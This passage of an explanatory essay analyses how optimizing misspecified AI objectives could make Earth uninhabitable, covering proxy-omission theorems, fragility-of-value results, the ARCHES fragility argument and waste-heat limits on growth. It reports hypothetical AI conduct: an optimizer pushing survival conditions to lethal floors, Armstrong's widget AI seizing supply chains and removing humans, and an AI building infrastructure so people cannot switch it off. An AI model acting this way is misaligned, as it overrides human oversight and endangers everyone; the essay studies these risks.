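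In this version, the air becomes lethal when output reaches 4.17, which is 98% of the factory's maximum. The optimizer kills everyone by continuing past that point to gain the remaining 2%.

Finally, suppose the air can't fall below 1, perhaps because the factory can't make it any worse than that. The optimizer stops at (4.17, 1), which is worth 5.17. Nobody dies, and people who began at (2, 2) are better off.

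| Floor on y | Effect of y below 1 | Value where the proxy ends | Actual loss from (3, 3) | Actual loss from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less beauty | 4.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| −10 | Less beauty | −5.68 | 11.68 | 9.68 |
| 0 | Everyone dies | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | Everyone would die, but y can't fall that far | 5.17 | 0.83 | −1.17 |

The proxy is x in every row, and the omitted variable, y, always goes to its floor. Where that floor lies and how value changes above it determine whether the result is a modest gain or extinction. The versions with a lethal level violate Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that U is continuous and always rises with each feature. But Theorem 1 doesn't need that assumption, so y still ends at its floor.

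These figures describe only the end of the process. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) tracks the whole process in an invented case where a system chooses among a few outputs of known true quality. The average true score starts at 0.3085. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As the optimizer gradually shifts probability toward outputs with high proxy scores, the average true score rises to about 0.666, then drops to 0.398, still above the start. Another method, which selects high-scoring outputs, reaches about 0.680 and then falls toward 0.100, well below the start.

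A different proxy in the same example overrates an output that is already common. With this proxy, both methods make results worse from the start, even though the largest overestimate is 0.9 for each proxy. This supports Sienicki and Sienicki's caution that stronger optimization doesn't always reduce true performance and that the effect depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

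### Objectives that mention everything

An objective can include everything people care about and still go wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and three colleagues ask whether an AI could have disastrous values even if its training guarantees a certain degree of resemblance to human values. In their scenario, researchers train the AI and then let it optimize the world.

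In this model, an optimizer is a rule that changes the probabilities of different states. With no power, it leaves them unchanged. As its power grows, the expected score on the AI's values never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lies on states that score close to the maximum. The AI's value function is *η-catastrophic* if, for every such optimizer and every set of starting probabilities, expected human value ends up at or below η. It is *catastrophic* if that value falls to the level of the worst possible state.

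The word "every" makes this definition demanding. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the work, Cross explains that some value functions lead to bad states under certain optimizers and better ones under others. These functions don't count as catastrophic, so the paper's results leave out some dangerous cases.

#### A finite number of states

The paper's simplest model has a finite number of states, which humans and the AI each score from 0 to 1. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Humans give 0.9 to the setting that sends both trains straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings that turn one train, and 0 to the setting that makes them crash. The AI gives the first three settings the same scores as humans do, but gives the crash a 1.

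Suppose the four settings start out equally likely, so expected human value is 0.5. One of the paper's optimizers multiplies the probability of each setting by eᵏᵍ, where g is the AI's score for that setting and k is the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At k = 10, the crash is 70% likely and expected human value is 0.26. At k = 50, the crash is more than 99% likely.

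One mistake is enough here because humans don't consider any setting perfect, so the AI can rank the crash above all the others. If humans give some states a perfect 1, the AI's values are catastrophic only if it also underrates all of those states, since otherwise an optimizer could choose one of them. With a million states, 1,000 of them perfect, the AI would have to be wrong about at least 1,001 (assuming that humans use at least three different scores), which makes catastrophe easier to rule out. But a railway with only 20 switches has more than a million settings, and if none is perfect, researchers can rule out catastrophe only by getting every score right.

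#### A continuous world

In the continuous model, researchers can ensure that the AI's values are close to human values in almost every state. They choose a tolerance and a probability, both as small as they like, and the chance that the two sets of values differ by more than the tolerance in a randomly sampled state is below that probability. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic value function can always satisfy this guarantee.

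The construction starts with the human value function and adds a narrow spike at the worst state, where the AI's score rises to 1. It also trims the highest and lowest scores elsewhere and adds a spike down to 0, so the AI's scores still cover the full range. The spikes can be narrow enough that random sampling almost always misses them, but an extreme optimizer moves toward the highest score, so it ends up at the worst state.

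This is compatible with the earlier result that optimizing a proxy never wrong by more than ε makes people worse off by at most 2ε. That result requires a limit on the error in every state, and here the limit holds only in nearly every state. Cross accepts that a limit everywhere would rule out the worst value functions but doubts that anyone could guarantee it in practice, because a very local change can greatly increase the largest error.

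#### The wrong exchange rate

In the paper's remaining model, the AI's objective includes every feature that humans care about and always increases with each, but it may trade them off at a different rate than humans would. The optimizer then goes to a state where no feature can rise unless another falls, which can still be bad. The paper's example is a restaurant AI whose objective includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the objective gives enough weight to the number of meals, the AI buys cheap ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

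Neth's example shows that undervaluing something can have the same result as omitting it. Suppose the proxy is x + y/20, so beauty counts a twentieth as much as happiness. With the floor at zero, the optimizer still eliminates beauty, just as it would if the proxy left beauty out. Keeping the last unit of beauty would mean giving up about 1/19 of a unit of happiness, and it adds only 1/20 to the proxy.

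With the floor at −10, however, that weight of 1/20 stops the optimizer at y ≈ −0.07, where value is about 4.2 instead of −5.7. Reducing beauty further would add too little happiness to outweigh the loss, even at that small weight. In the version where people die when y falls below 1, the weight must be at least 1/9 to keep them alive. A small weight on an omitted variable can therefore prevent an unlimited fall without being large enough to keep people alive.

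#### What the results leave open

Cross and colleagues define catastrophe relative to a threshold η, not the status quo. The threshold can be any number from the value of the worst state up to just below the value of the best. In Neth's original example, happiness alone is a 4.5-catastrophic objective because maximizing it always leads to a value of 4.25, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain from it. An outright catastrophe can't be an improvement, since no starting point is worse than the worst state, but the worst state in a model need not involve anyone's death and, in the restaurant example, could be a very bad dinner.

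The theorems don't show how likely training is to produce a bad value function. The authors say that the spiked function isn't particularly natural and that, if the guarantee is strict, they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with humanity. Calculating the chance of catastrophe would require a probability for each value function that training might produce. One common approach gives simpler functions a higher probability, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Cross writes that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

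A research note, *Formalizing the fragility of values*, argues for moderation more directly. It points out that small changes in values usually have small effects. For example, if a smooth bowl represents how far each state is from ideal, moving the bowl slightly moves its lowest point slightly. The authors believe that a substantial fraction of the approximate values an AI might really acquire would lead to catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimization, and that another substantial fraction would lead to a good outcome. They give no calculation to support this.

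### A result that uses today as the baseline

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to the present. Their baseline, *contemporary value*, is the best that people can expect from an AI that acts with no information about the world or human preferences. Such an AI is useless but harmless, like a humanoid robot with a randomly wired brain that falls over and lies there. They treat this as equivalent to having no AI, and they count a result as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold no higher than that baseline.

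They compare this robot with a superintelligent one that pursues a random goal. The second robot can transform the world, and since few arrangements of the world are any good for people, its expected value is close to zero. To stay above the threshold, a very capable AI needs an objective that contains enough information about what people want. The authors prove that the number of bits of information is at least

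(1/p) × D.

Here p is the probability that a capable AI could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the value of pursuing a random goal. The factor 1/p appears because any one good outcome might turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a random goal yields about 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, less than a phone photo. If p is one in 10¹⁵, the minimum is about 290 terabytes. So the result is alarming only if every particular outcome is extremely hard to attain or a random goal is worth almost nothing. Marklund and colleagues argue that both are realistic for an AI whose outcomes are long, detailed histories of events. They estimate that describing one outcome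 might take terabytes and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. An AI that learned that people dislike one future without oxygen would have no reason to think they would dislike another such future. The paper acknowledges this limitation and extends the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the value of one group carries no information about the value of another. It argues that grouping doesn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

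That argument is plausible for groups of nearly identical histories but not for broad ones, such as all futures in which people are alive and can breathe. A capable AI could almost certainly bring about at least one of those futures, so p for that group is close to 1 and the minimum falls to about 2.3 bits. The low minimum means that the case for inevitable catastrophe depends on how broadly an AI can generalize from what people tell it, which the theorem takes as given. A few bits still might not be enough to make an AI safe, because the formula gives only a minimum and futures in that group differ greatly in value.

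## Are survival conditions among the things that get pushed?

Some survival conditions do get pushed. Industry uses land, fresh water and energy that people also need, and it gives off heat and gases that change the surrounding air. Other conditions, such as the strength of gravity, have no obvious connection to how much a factory produces. Optimization changes an omitted variable only if changing it helps the objective or is a side effect of something else that does.

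In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, lowering any attribute omitted from the objective always helps the optimizer, because every attribute draws on the same budget. That assumption is reasonable for website features that compete for screen space, but for the oxygen in the air it is a claim about physics that could be false.

### Which conditions would an optimizer change?

In a mild climate, people need only a constant supply of oxygen, drinkable water and digestible food to survive, according to *Natural Resources and Population*. A mild climate itself involves several conditions that people rarely notice, including tolerable temperature and air pressure, low radiation and no poisons.

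Food and water are the most exposed, because producing them takes land, fresh water and energy that industry can use directly. These resources fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem well, because an optimizer that gives people no weight has a reason to keep taking land, down to the last hectare, as long as each additional hectare would raise its objective.

Temperature and air chemistry are different because industry mostly changes them as by-products. A factory gives off heat even though it doesn't benefit from a hot planet. How much these conditions change depends on how much industry there is and how well its machines cope with the change. Suppose a factory's output is x and the temperature outside is 15 + 2x degrees Celsius. The added heat interferes with the machines, so net production is x − k(2x)², where k measures how sensitive they are to heat.

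- If k is 1/200, net production peaks at x = 25, when the temperature is 65 °C and nobody could live outside.
- If k is 1/20, it peaks at x = 2.5, when the temperature is a pleasant 20 °C.

The objective ignores people in both cases. They survive in the second only because the machines tolerate heat even less well than they do.

Gravity, the length of the day and natural radiation from rocks have no clear link to ordinary production. The theorem's proof fails for such conditions because lowering them frees no resources for other uses. The optimizer has no reason to change or protect them, so they stay roughly as they were.

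This sorting depends on scale, since an industry that took the planet apart for raw material would change gravity too. Some conditions also fit more than one description, since a factory can both use up a river and poison it. The pressure doesn't have to come from a single machine. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes futures in which humanity dies out as a result of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause.

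### People need a range, not as much as possible

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of each attribute is always better, which Neth also states explicitly. Food roughly fits this assumption, because people can leave what they don't want to eat. Temperature and oxygen don't fit it. Too little oxygen suffocates people, but breathing pure oxygen at normal pressure for days damages the lungs.

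Temperature does not fit the theorem even if it is split into two attributes, the margin below the hottest survivable temperature and the margin above the coldest, though people want some of each. The proof requires the optimizer to be able to lower one attribute without raising another, which is impossible here because the two margins always add up to the same number. If the theorem did apply, an optimizer whose objective omitted both margins would push both to their minimum, and the world would be too hot and too cold at once.

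We therefore can't infer from the theorem whether the temperature would move, or in which direction. That depends on the physics of whatever the optimizer builds.

In another respect, ranges make the argument for extinction easier. Russell wrote of extreme values, but a survival condition can fail long before it reaches one. Air can get much hotter than 70 °C, but that temperature would already kill anyone who had to stay in it. An optimizer could make the planet uninhabitable without pushing any condition close to its physical limit.

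### A car in a hurry and a modest widget factory

Suppose an engineer tells a self-driving car only to get its passenger to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction leaves out speed limits, comfortable acceleration, other traffic rules and the survival of everyone on the road. The car accelerates harder and drives faster because doing so saves time. This puts the passenger at risk, even though harming the passenger would not make the trip any faster.

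On ordinary trips the omissions hardly matter, because some omitted variables are correlated with the stated goal and others barely change, such as whether the passengers survive a normal drive to the airport. The omissions start to matter when the car optimizes harder or drives in conditions unlike those its designers expected.

Having the car learn the missing goals from human drivers would help, but it could go wrong in two ways. Every successful trip puts carbon dioxide into the air, so the car might conclude that drivers want more of it. And if no recorded trip includes a fatal crash, or a driver slowing down to avoid one, the car has no evidence that staying alive is worth arriving late. Many survival conditions are like this second case. The oxygen in outdoor air has stayed close to 21% throughout recorded history, so nobody's everyday behavior shows how much they would give up to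 keep it there. An AI that learns from human writing can still find out that people need oxygen, but knowing this doesn't give it a reason to protect the supply.

The car is dangerous because its goal has no upper limit. In the post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asks whether a modest goal would be safer. An AI that makes widgets can choose among five plans: make them the conventional way, make them more efficiently, invent new methods, dominate the world's widget industry, or take over the world and devote everything to widgets. If its goal is to make as many as possible, the last plan is the most attractive. But suppose its designers want only 15 widgets, which a conventional factory can easily make.

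They might score the AI by −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, so that 15 earns the best possible score of zero. Because machines break and deliveries arrive late, v varies. The expected score is

−(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)².

An ordinary factory can bring the second term to zero by making 15 widgets on average. The AI can then improve its score only by reducing the variance. If the standard deviation of output is 3 widgets, the expected score is −9. If spare machines reduce the standard deviation to 1, the expected score rises to −1, and if control of the suppliers reduces it to 0.1, the expected score rises to −0.01.

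So an AI can benefit from an extraordinary degree of control even when ordinary values satisfy its goal. Armstrong suggests that the AI might build excess capacity, take over its supply chains and remove any humans who might get in the way. That could mean most humans, since few nations would tolerate a powerful AI limiting their power. One reader added that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to seek some control of this kind, because a rival with different goals might otherwise take over.

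The example is better evidence for a struggle over control than for a change in survival conditions. If people die in it, they die because they are obstacles, and their air and food need not have changed. An AI that wanted steady production might even keep the climate steadier than people do, though at whatever temperature suited the factory. Each further step also gains the AI much less. In the numbers above, the spare machines add 8 points, control of the suppliers adds 0.99, and removing every remaining disturbance could add only 0.01. The AI would gain from a takeover only if it lost less than that in the process.

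### Why large changes would probably be bad for people

The case for expecting harm is stronger when it starts from how well the present world already suits people. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot can still work out that the vase matters to her, because she has been walking around the room for some time and the vase would probably be broken by now if she didn't care about it.

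They argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot that acts is more likely to spoil things than one that does nothing. They used this idea to design an algorithm that considers what Alice might have done in the past and infers which goals would explain the room's current state. In small simulated worlds, the algorithm kept the robot from breaking the vase but still allowed useful changes. In one test, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot learned to put in another. Two methods that simply penalized change couldn't do this when the robot's instructions mentioned only the door.

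The algorithm failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that she had avoided breaking it, so the robot smashed it.

The algorithm fails in a similar way with oxygen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't infer that anyone wants oxygen, because the air contains enough of it in spite of what people do, not because of it. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but think it may matter for more capable systems. It is a serious problem for an argument about extinction, because the algorithm protects what people have arranged, and the most basic survival conditions existed before people did.

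Changing a condition could be harmful whether people arranged it or evolved to fit it. Marklund and colleagues give both as reasons why the present suits human preferences, and add that people keep improving things. In one of their examples, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, and people want it near one square and far from another. Past effort has brought it fairly close to the good square, and people keep moving it closer. If nobody deploys an AI, the expected value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. A path unrelated to human preferences has an expected value of zero.

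They call the value of such an unrelated path *orthogonal value*, and measure how catastrophic a result is by how far it falls toward that level. For example, players of the computer game Minecraft build cities out of blocks. If a program filled a billion spaces with blocks chosen at random from 440 types, the result would almost certainly contain no buildings or parks. It would still be far better than the worst possible city, which only someone who knew the players' fears could design.

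Neth's condition of Actual Balance relies on a similar idea about the status quo. But a random arrangement is only a standard of comparison and doesn't predict what would happen. Marklund and colleagues first tried to define their standard as the result of a highly capable AI pursuing an unrelated goal. They gave that up because the result would depend on facts about the environment that aren't obvious, the same facts that an argument for extinction needs.

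### The human fragility argument

Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applies this reasoning directly to survival. The report concerns *prepotent* AI, meaning AI that would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. The argument has three steps:

1. Human survival depends on many specific conditions. Critch and Krueger list oxygen, liquid water, the absence of poisons, radiation, air pressure, temperature and digestible food.
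2. Most possible future states of the Earth violate at least one of them.
3. A prepotent AI that nobody has tried to make safe would therefore probably bring about a state in which humans can't survive.

They compare the result to a planet picked at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. Machines can tolerate a wider range of conditions, and engineers already build them to work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. This is some reason to think that by-products could far exceed what humans can survive before they interfered with the machines.

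Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but point out that there are many. If each of the seven conditions has a 5% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If the conditions share a cause, so that all seven fail together or not at all, the chance is only 5%. A longer list therefore strengthens the argument only to the extent that the conditions can fail separately.

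The comparison with a random planet is weaker because the future Earth would develop from the present one through particular industrial processes, some of which affect the air much more than others. Humans have already transformed their habitat through farming and industry on a scale that meets the report's standard, and they survived. But they were directing that transformation and could change course when something went wrong.

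Critch and Krueger recognize that the odds depend on which AI systems people build and how carefully they build them. They say that without a rigorous theory of global human safety, it is hard to tell how dangerous any particular system would be. Their argument makes it reasonable to expect that a very large and careless transformation would be lethal, but we can't infer from it how large the transformation would have to be or which condition would fail first.

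### How far can conditions change?

The best-known heat limit uses the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. It shows how far evaporation, and therefore sweating, can cool something. *An Adaptability Limit to Climate Change Due to Heat Stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) puts the limit at 35 °C. Human skin is about that temperature, so above the limit the body can't shed its own heat, even in the shade, and several hours of exposure would be fatal.

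Later laboratory work found lower limits. In *Evaluating the 35°C Wet-Bulb Temperature Adaptability Threshold*, Vecellio, Wolf, Cottle and colleagues (2022) put young, healthy adults in a heated chamber to find the conditions in which their body temperature kept rising. This happened at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30 to 31 °C in humid air, and about 25 to 28 °C in hotter, drier air. Passing these limits is dangerous but not immediately fatal, and the limits are probably lower for older people.

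*Hazards of Nitrogen Asphyxiation* (US Chemical Safety Board, 2003) lists the effects of low oxygen, and the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sets a level at which carbon dioxide is immediately dangerous. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates the food energy people need to stay at a minimum healthy weight with light activity.

| Condition | Typical today | Limit without protection | Source |
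|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and humidity (wet-bulb) | Rarely above 31 °C | 35 °C in theory; about 25 to 31 °C in the laboratory | Sherwood and Huber; Vecellio and colleagues |
| Oxygen | 21% of the air | Unconsciousness and death below about 10% | Chemical Safety Board |
| Carbon dioxide | About 0.04% of the air | Immediately dangerous at 4% | NIOSH |
| Food | About 3,000 kilocalories per person per day | About 1,800 on average | FAO |

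Some conditions can change much more than others before people can no longer survive. Oxygen would have to fall by about half. Carbon dioxide would have to rise about a hundredfold to poison people directly, though it would warm the planet long before that. The margin for heat is only a few degrees in the hottest humid places. People can also adapt to some extent. Tens of thousands live in La Rinconada, a mining town in Peru about 5,100 meters above sea level, where each breath contains only a little more than half as much oxygen as at the coast.

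Air mixes around the world, so a lethal loss of oxygen would reach everyone. Heat spreads less evenly, so warming that made the tropics deadly could leave the far north habitable. Estimating how much energy use would push the whole planet past the heat limit requires a separate calculation.

### Leaving the range kills only people without protection

People already live in places where the surroundings would kill them without protection. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously since 2000, with a near vacuum outside. Submariners spend months underwater, and people spend the winter at the South Pole. If the atmosphere became lethal today, it would kill nearly everyone, because few people have both a sealed shelter and a supply of breathable air. Humans would go extinct only if those few died too.

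Their prospects would depend on how long they could keep the shelter working. The space station gets food and spare parts from Earth, and a submarine eventually has to return to port for supplies. Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, was an attempt to do without such help. In 1991, eight people moved in for two years. Within about sixteen months, the oxygen had fallen from 21% to below 15%, largely because microbes in the soil were using it up. The managers had to pump in more, which they could do because there was plenty of oxygen outside.

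An economy run by advanced AI would presumably have technology that could solve such problems. But shelters need energy, materials and space, all of which industry can also use. Once the air outside is lethal, people's survival depends on whether they can keep enough of those resources for themselves.

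## How much industrial growth can the Earth's heat balance bear?

The Earth could bear roughly a hundredfold increase in human energy use, but probably not a thousandfold one. A hundredfold increase would heat the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A thousandfold increase could start a process that ends with the oceans boiling away. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the 1960s, and at that pace a thousandfold increase would take more than three centuries. If automated industry doubled every year, the same increase would take ten years.

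Yudkowsky and Soares use this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Spoken Goods' *Modern Wisdom*, a summary of Yudkowsky's October 2025 interview on the podcast of that name, lists it as the first of three routes to extinction, in which an AI builds factories that build more factories and people die as a side effect when the planet overheats. In quotations collected in *foyle's shortform*, Yudkowsky expects such an AI to build its own infrastructure so that humans can't switch it off. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares makes much the same argument from human fragility as Critch and Krueger, and expects even people in the Amazon or near the North Pole to die.

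### Why energy use heats the planet

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, known as *waste heat*. A car engine turns part of its fuel's energy directly into heat and the rest into motion, which friction and the brakes then turn into heat. A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. A little energy doesn't become heat, such as light that escapes into space, but Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, treat waste heat as roughly equal to energy use. More efficient machines do more with each unit of energy, but nearly all of that energy still becomes heat.

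A hot pan cools mainly by warming the air around it. The Earth has only a vacuum around it, so it can lose heat only by radiating it to space, mostly as infrared light. A warmer object radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). A planet that receives extra heat therefore warms until it radiates as much as it takes in. If F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, Q the waste heat and T₀ the starting temperature, Balbi and Lingam's model gives a warming of

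ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^¼ − 1].

With T₀ at 288 K (15 °C), waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight warms the planet by about 0.7 °C. This figure is probably too low, because warming also melts reflective ice and adds water vapor, a greenhouse gas, to the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square meter and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, an amount equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would cause about 1.8 °C of warming. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

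### The budget

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives the figures for a simple heat budget. About 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight reach the Earth each year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The planet reflects 30% and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. People use 633 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun therefore heats the Earth about 6,000 times as much as human energy use does.

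The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over its whole surface, and waste heat adds about 0.04. The greenhouse gases added by people trap about 2.7, so waste heat now contributes very little to global warming. But after six doublings, waste heat would be 64 times as large, or about 2.5 watts per square meter. That is slightly over 1% of absorbed sunlight, close to the present effect of the added greenhouse gases, and a little under two-thirds of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. Waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight after 12.6 doublings.

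People's own needs would use only a small part of this budget. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, waste heat would be about 0.4 watts per square meter. Waste heat would become lethal only with growth far beyond that, which is easier to imagine from an optimizer whose objective has no upper limit.

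### The runaway greenhouse

The Earth might lose the ability to cool itself long before waste heat matched sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain the mechanism in *The Runaway Greenhouse*. Normally, a warmer surface sends more heat to space, which limits the warming. But a hot ocean fills the air with water vapor, which blocks infrared light. When the vapor is thick enough, only its upper part can radiate to space. That part stays at the same temperature however hot the surface becomes, so the planet's heat loss has an upper limit.

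If the planet takes in more heat than the ceiling allows, it keeps warming until the surface reaches about 1,400 K, hot enough to glow at wavelengths that pass through water vapor. By then the whole ocean has evaporated and all life on the planet has died.

Estimates of the ceiling vary. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a published range of 280 to 310 watts per square meter, and *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites values of 293 and 276. The Earth now absorbs and emits about 239. Across these estimates, waste heat would have to add about 37 to 71 watts per square meter to reach the ceiling, which would take ten or eleven doublings.

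These estimates mostly come from models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air saturated with water. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte et al., 2013) instead used a three-dimensional climate model, in which dry subtropical regions let out more heat than saturated air can. The runaway began when average incoming sunlight reached about 375 watts per square meter, up from 341 today. At today's reflectivity, the Earth would absorb about 24 of those 34 additional watts, and waste heat would reach that level after doubling about nine times. This conversion from sunlight to waste heat is rough, because melting ice lowers reflectivity and factories don't heat the same places as sunlight.

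Goldblatt and Watson think that adding carbon dioxide is unlikely to cause a full runaway greenhouse, even in principle, though they don't rule out a much hotter climate. Waste heat is different because it adds directly to the energy that the planet has to lose. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* describes the same effect on planets heated from inside by tides. Such a planet can stay below the runaway limit on starlight alone but exceed it once the internal heat is included.

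People would be in danger before the runaway started. Balbi and Lingam cite Sherwood and Huber's estimate that 12 °C of warming would make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans. Waste heat of about 16 watts per square meter would cause that much warming if the IPCC's figure for warming per watt still held for such a large change. In Leconte and colleagues' model, land surfaces can reach about 100 °C before the runaway begins, while the sea stays much cooler.

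| Level of waste heat | Watts per square meter | Doublings from today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if energy use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 2.4 | 5.9 | 180 | 6 |
| Enough for about 12 °C of warming | 16 | 8.7 | 260 | 9 |
| Start of a runaway greenhouse | 24 to 71 | 9.2 to 10.8 | 280 to 330 | 9 to 11 |
| Equal to absorbed sunlight | 238 | 12.6 | 380 | 13 |

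Industry would need to double only three to five times to go from causing a climate problem like today's to causing one that nobody could survive outdoors. That leaves a century or more to respond if industry grows 2.3% a year, but only three to five years if it doubles every year.

### How fast could energy use grow?

Energy use that grows by 2.3% a year increases tenfold each century. Nachtrieb and Smith give a similar average growth rate, 2.14%, for 1964 to 2024. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that at 2.3% growth the Earth would give off as much energy as the Sun by 3410. That result is absurd, so the calculation is a reason to expect growth to stop rather than a forecast.

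Published estimates of the heating agree fairly well with the table. Balbi and Lingam cite Chaisson's rough projection of about 10 °C of warming in 350 years if energy use keeps growing as it does today, and climate models that show up to about 1 °C in the next century. They conclude that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, if growth is around 1% a year. Their two thresholds are 6 °C of warming, which might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and 42 °C, at which the planet might start losing its water to space. In their formula, reaching 42 °C takes 172 watts per square meter, which is more than enough for a runaway by any of the estimates above. Their later dates are therefore probably too late, as they accept.

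Nachtrieb and Smith get a much shorter time by assuming faster growth. They calculate that at 15% growth, the surface would reach 100 °C in 67 years. AI's electricity use has recently grown at that rate, but they apply it to all human energy use, starting now. This makes their figure too short, because AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and they don't expect it to match all other uses until about 2050. Using 100 °C as the threshold, however, overstates how long humans could survive, because people would die well before the surface got that hot, as *The Kelvin Limit* points out.

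Doubling output every year requires an economy that can build its own workers. Binder assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work and can therefore operate robots. Today, building far more factories makes little sense because there aren't enough workers to run them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that builds robot workers could put nearly everything it produces into further growth. Using US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, Binder calculates that such an economy could double its output about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants brings it closer to two years.

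Growth would be slower at first because few of the necessary robots exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, a runaway greenhouse could begin after 13 to 15 years. If energy use instead doubled every two years after the first doubling, the runaway greenhouse could begin after 20 to 24 years.

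Nine or more doublings is a long way to extend this calculation. Binder holds technology fixed at 2017 methods and expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, probably because AI would find faster ways to grow. New methods might also use less energy per unit of output, but even a tenfold reduction would delay the heat limit by only a century at 2.3% growth, or a little over three years if output doubled every year.

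If industry doubled every year, the ocean would delay the warming by perhaps a year or two, though land would warm sooner. Heating the top 100 meters of ocean by 12 °C takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ joules, which an industry growing at that rate would release in about 11 years.

### Would the oceans boil?

People often describe this danger as boiling the oceans, which is physically possible, but everyone would be dead long before it happened. The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Heating that water from 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 5 × 10²⁶ joules, and then turning it into steam takes about six times that amount, for a total of about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules.

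- At today's rate of energy use, releasing that much heat would take nearly 6 million years.
- If waste heat equaled absorbed sunlight and none of it escaped to space, it would take nearly a thousand years.
- If energy use doubled every year and no heat escaped, it would take about 22 years. By then, industry would be using almost 700 times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

The first two figures assume that energy use stays constant. A runaway greenhouse could boil the oceans with less industry, since sunlight would do most of the heating, but it could be very slow. If the planet took in 1 watt per square meter more than it could lose, evaporating the oceans would take more than 200,000 years.

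Goldblatt and Watson explain that steam would add to the air pressure and raise the boiling point, so some liquid water would remain above 100 °C, until the temperature reached 647 K (374 °C). This matters little to people, because they would face lethal heat after about nine doublings. On the fastest of these schedules, that is some 13 years before industry had released enough heat to boil the oceans.

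### Solar power, sunshades and space

The budget includes energy from coal, oil, gas and nuclear plants, which would otherwise stay in the fuel. Solar power uses energy that already reaches the Earth. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a speculative essay on computing and heat, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar and wind power thermally safe because they only redirect existing energy flows.

Wind power adds no net heat, but solar power can. Balbi and Lingam point out that solar panels absorb light that the Earth would otherwise reflect. A perfect panel that absorbed all the light and turned it into electricity would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy it supplied, since the Earth reflects 30% of sunlight. Real panels can add more heat per unit of energy. A panel that reflects 10% of the light and turns 20% into electricity adds as much heat as it supplies electricity if the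 ground it covers used to reflect 30%, but adds none if the ground reflected 10%.

Solar power also has an upper limit. If perfect panels caught all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the planet would absorb about 340 watts per square meter, which is above every estimate of the ceiling for saturated air. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the energy down wouldn't avoid the problem, because all of that energy would be new heat.

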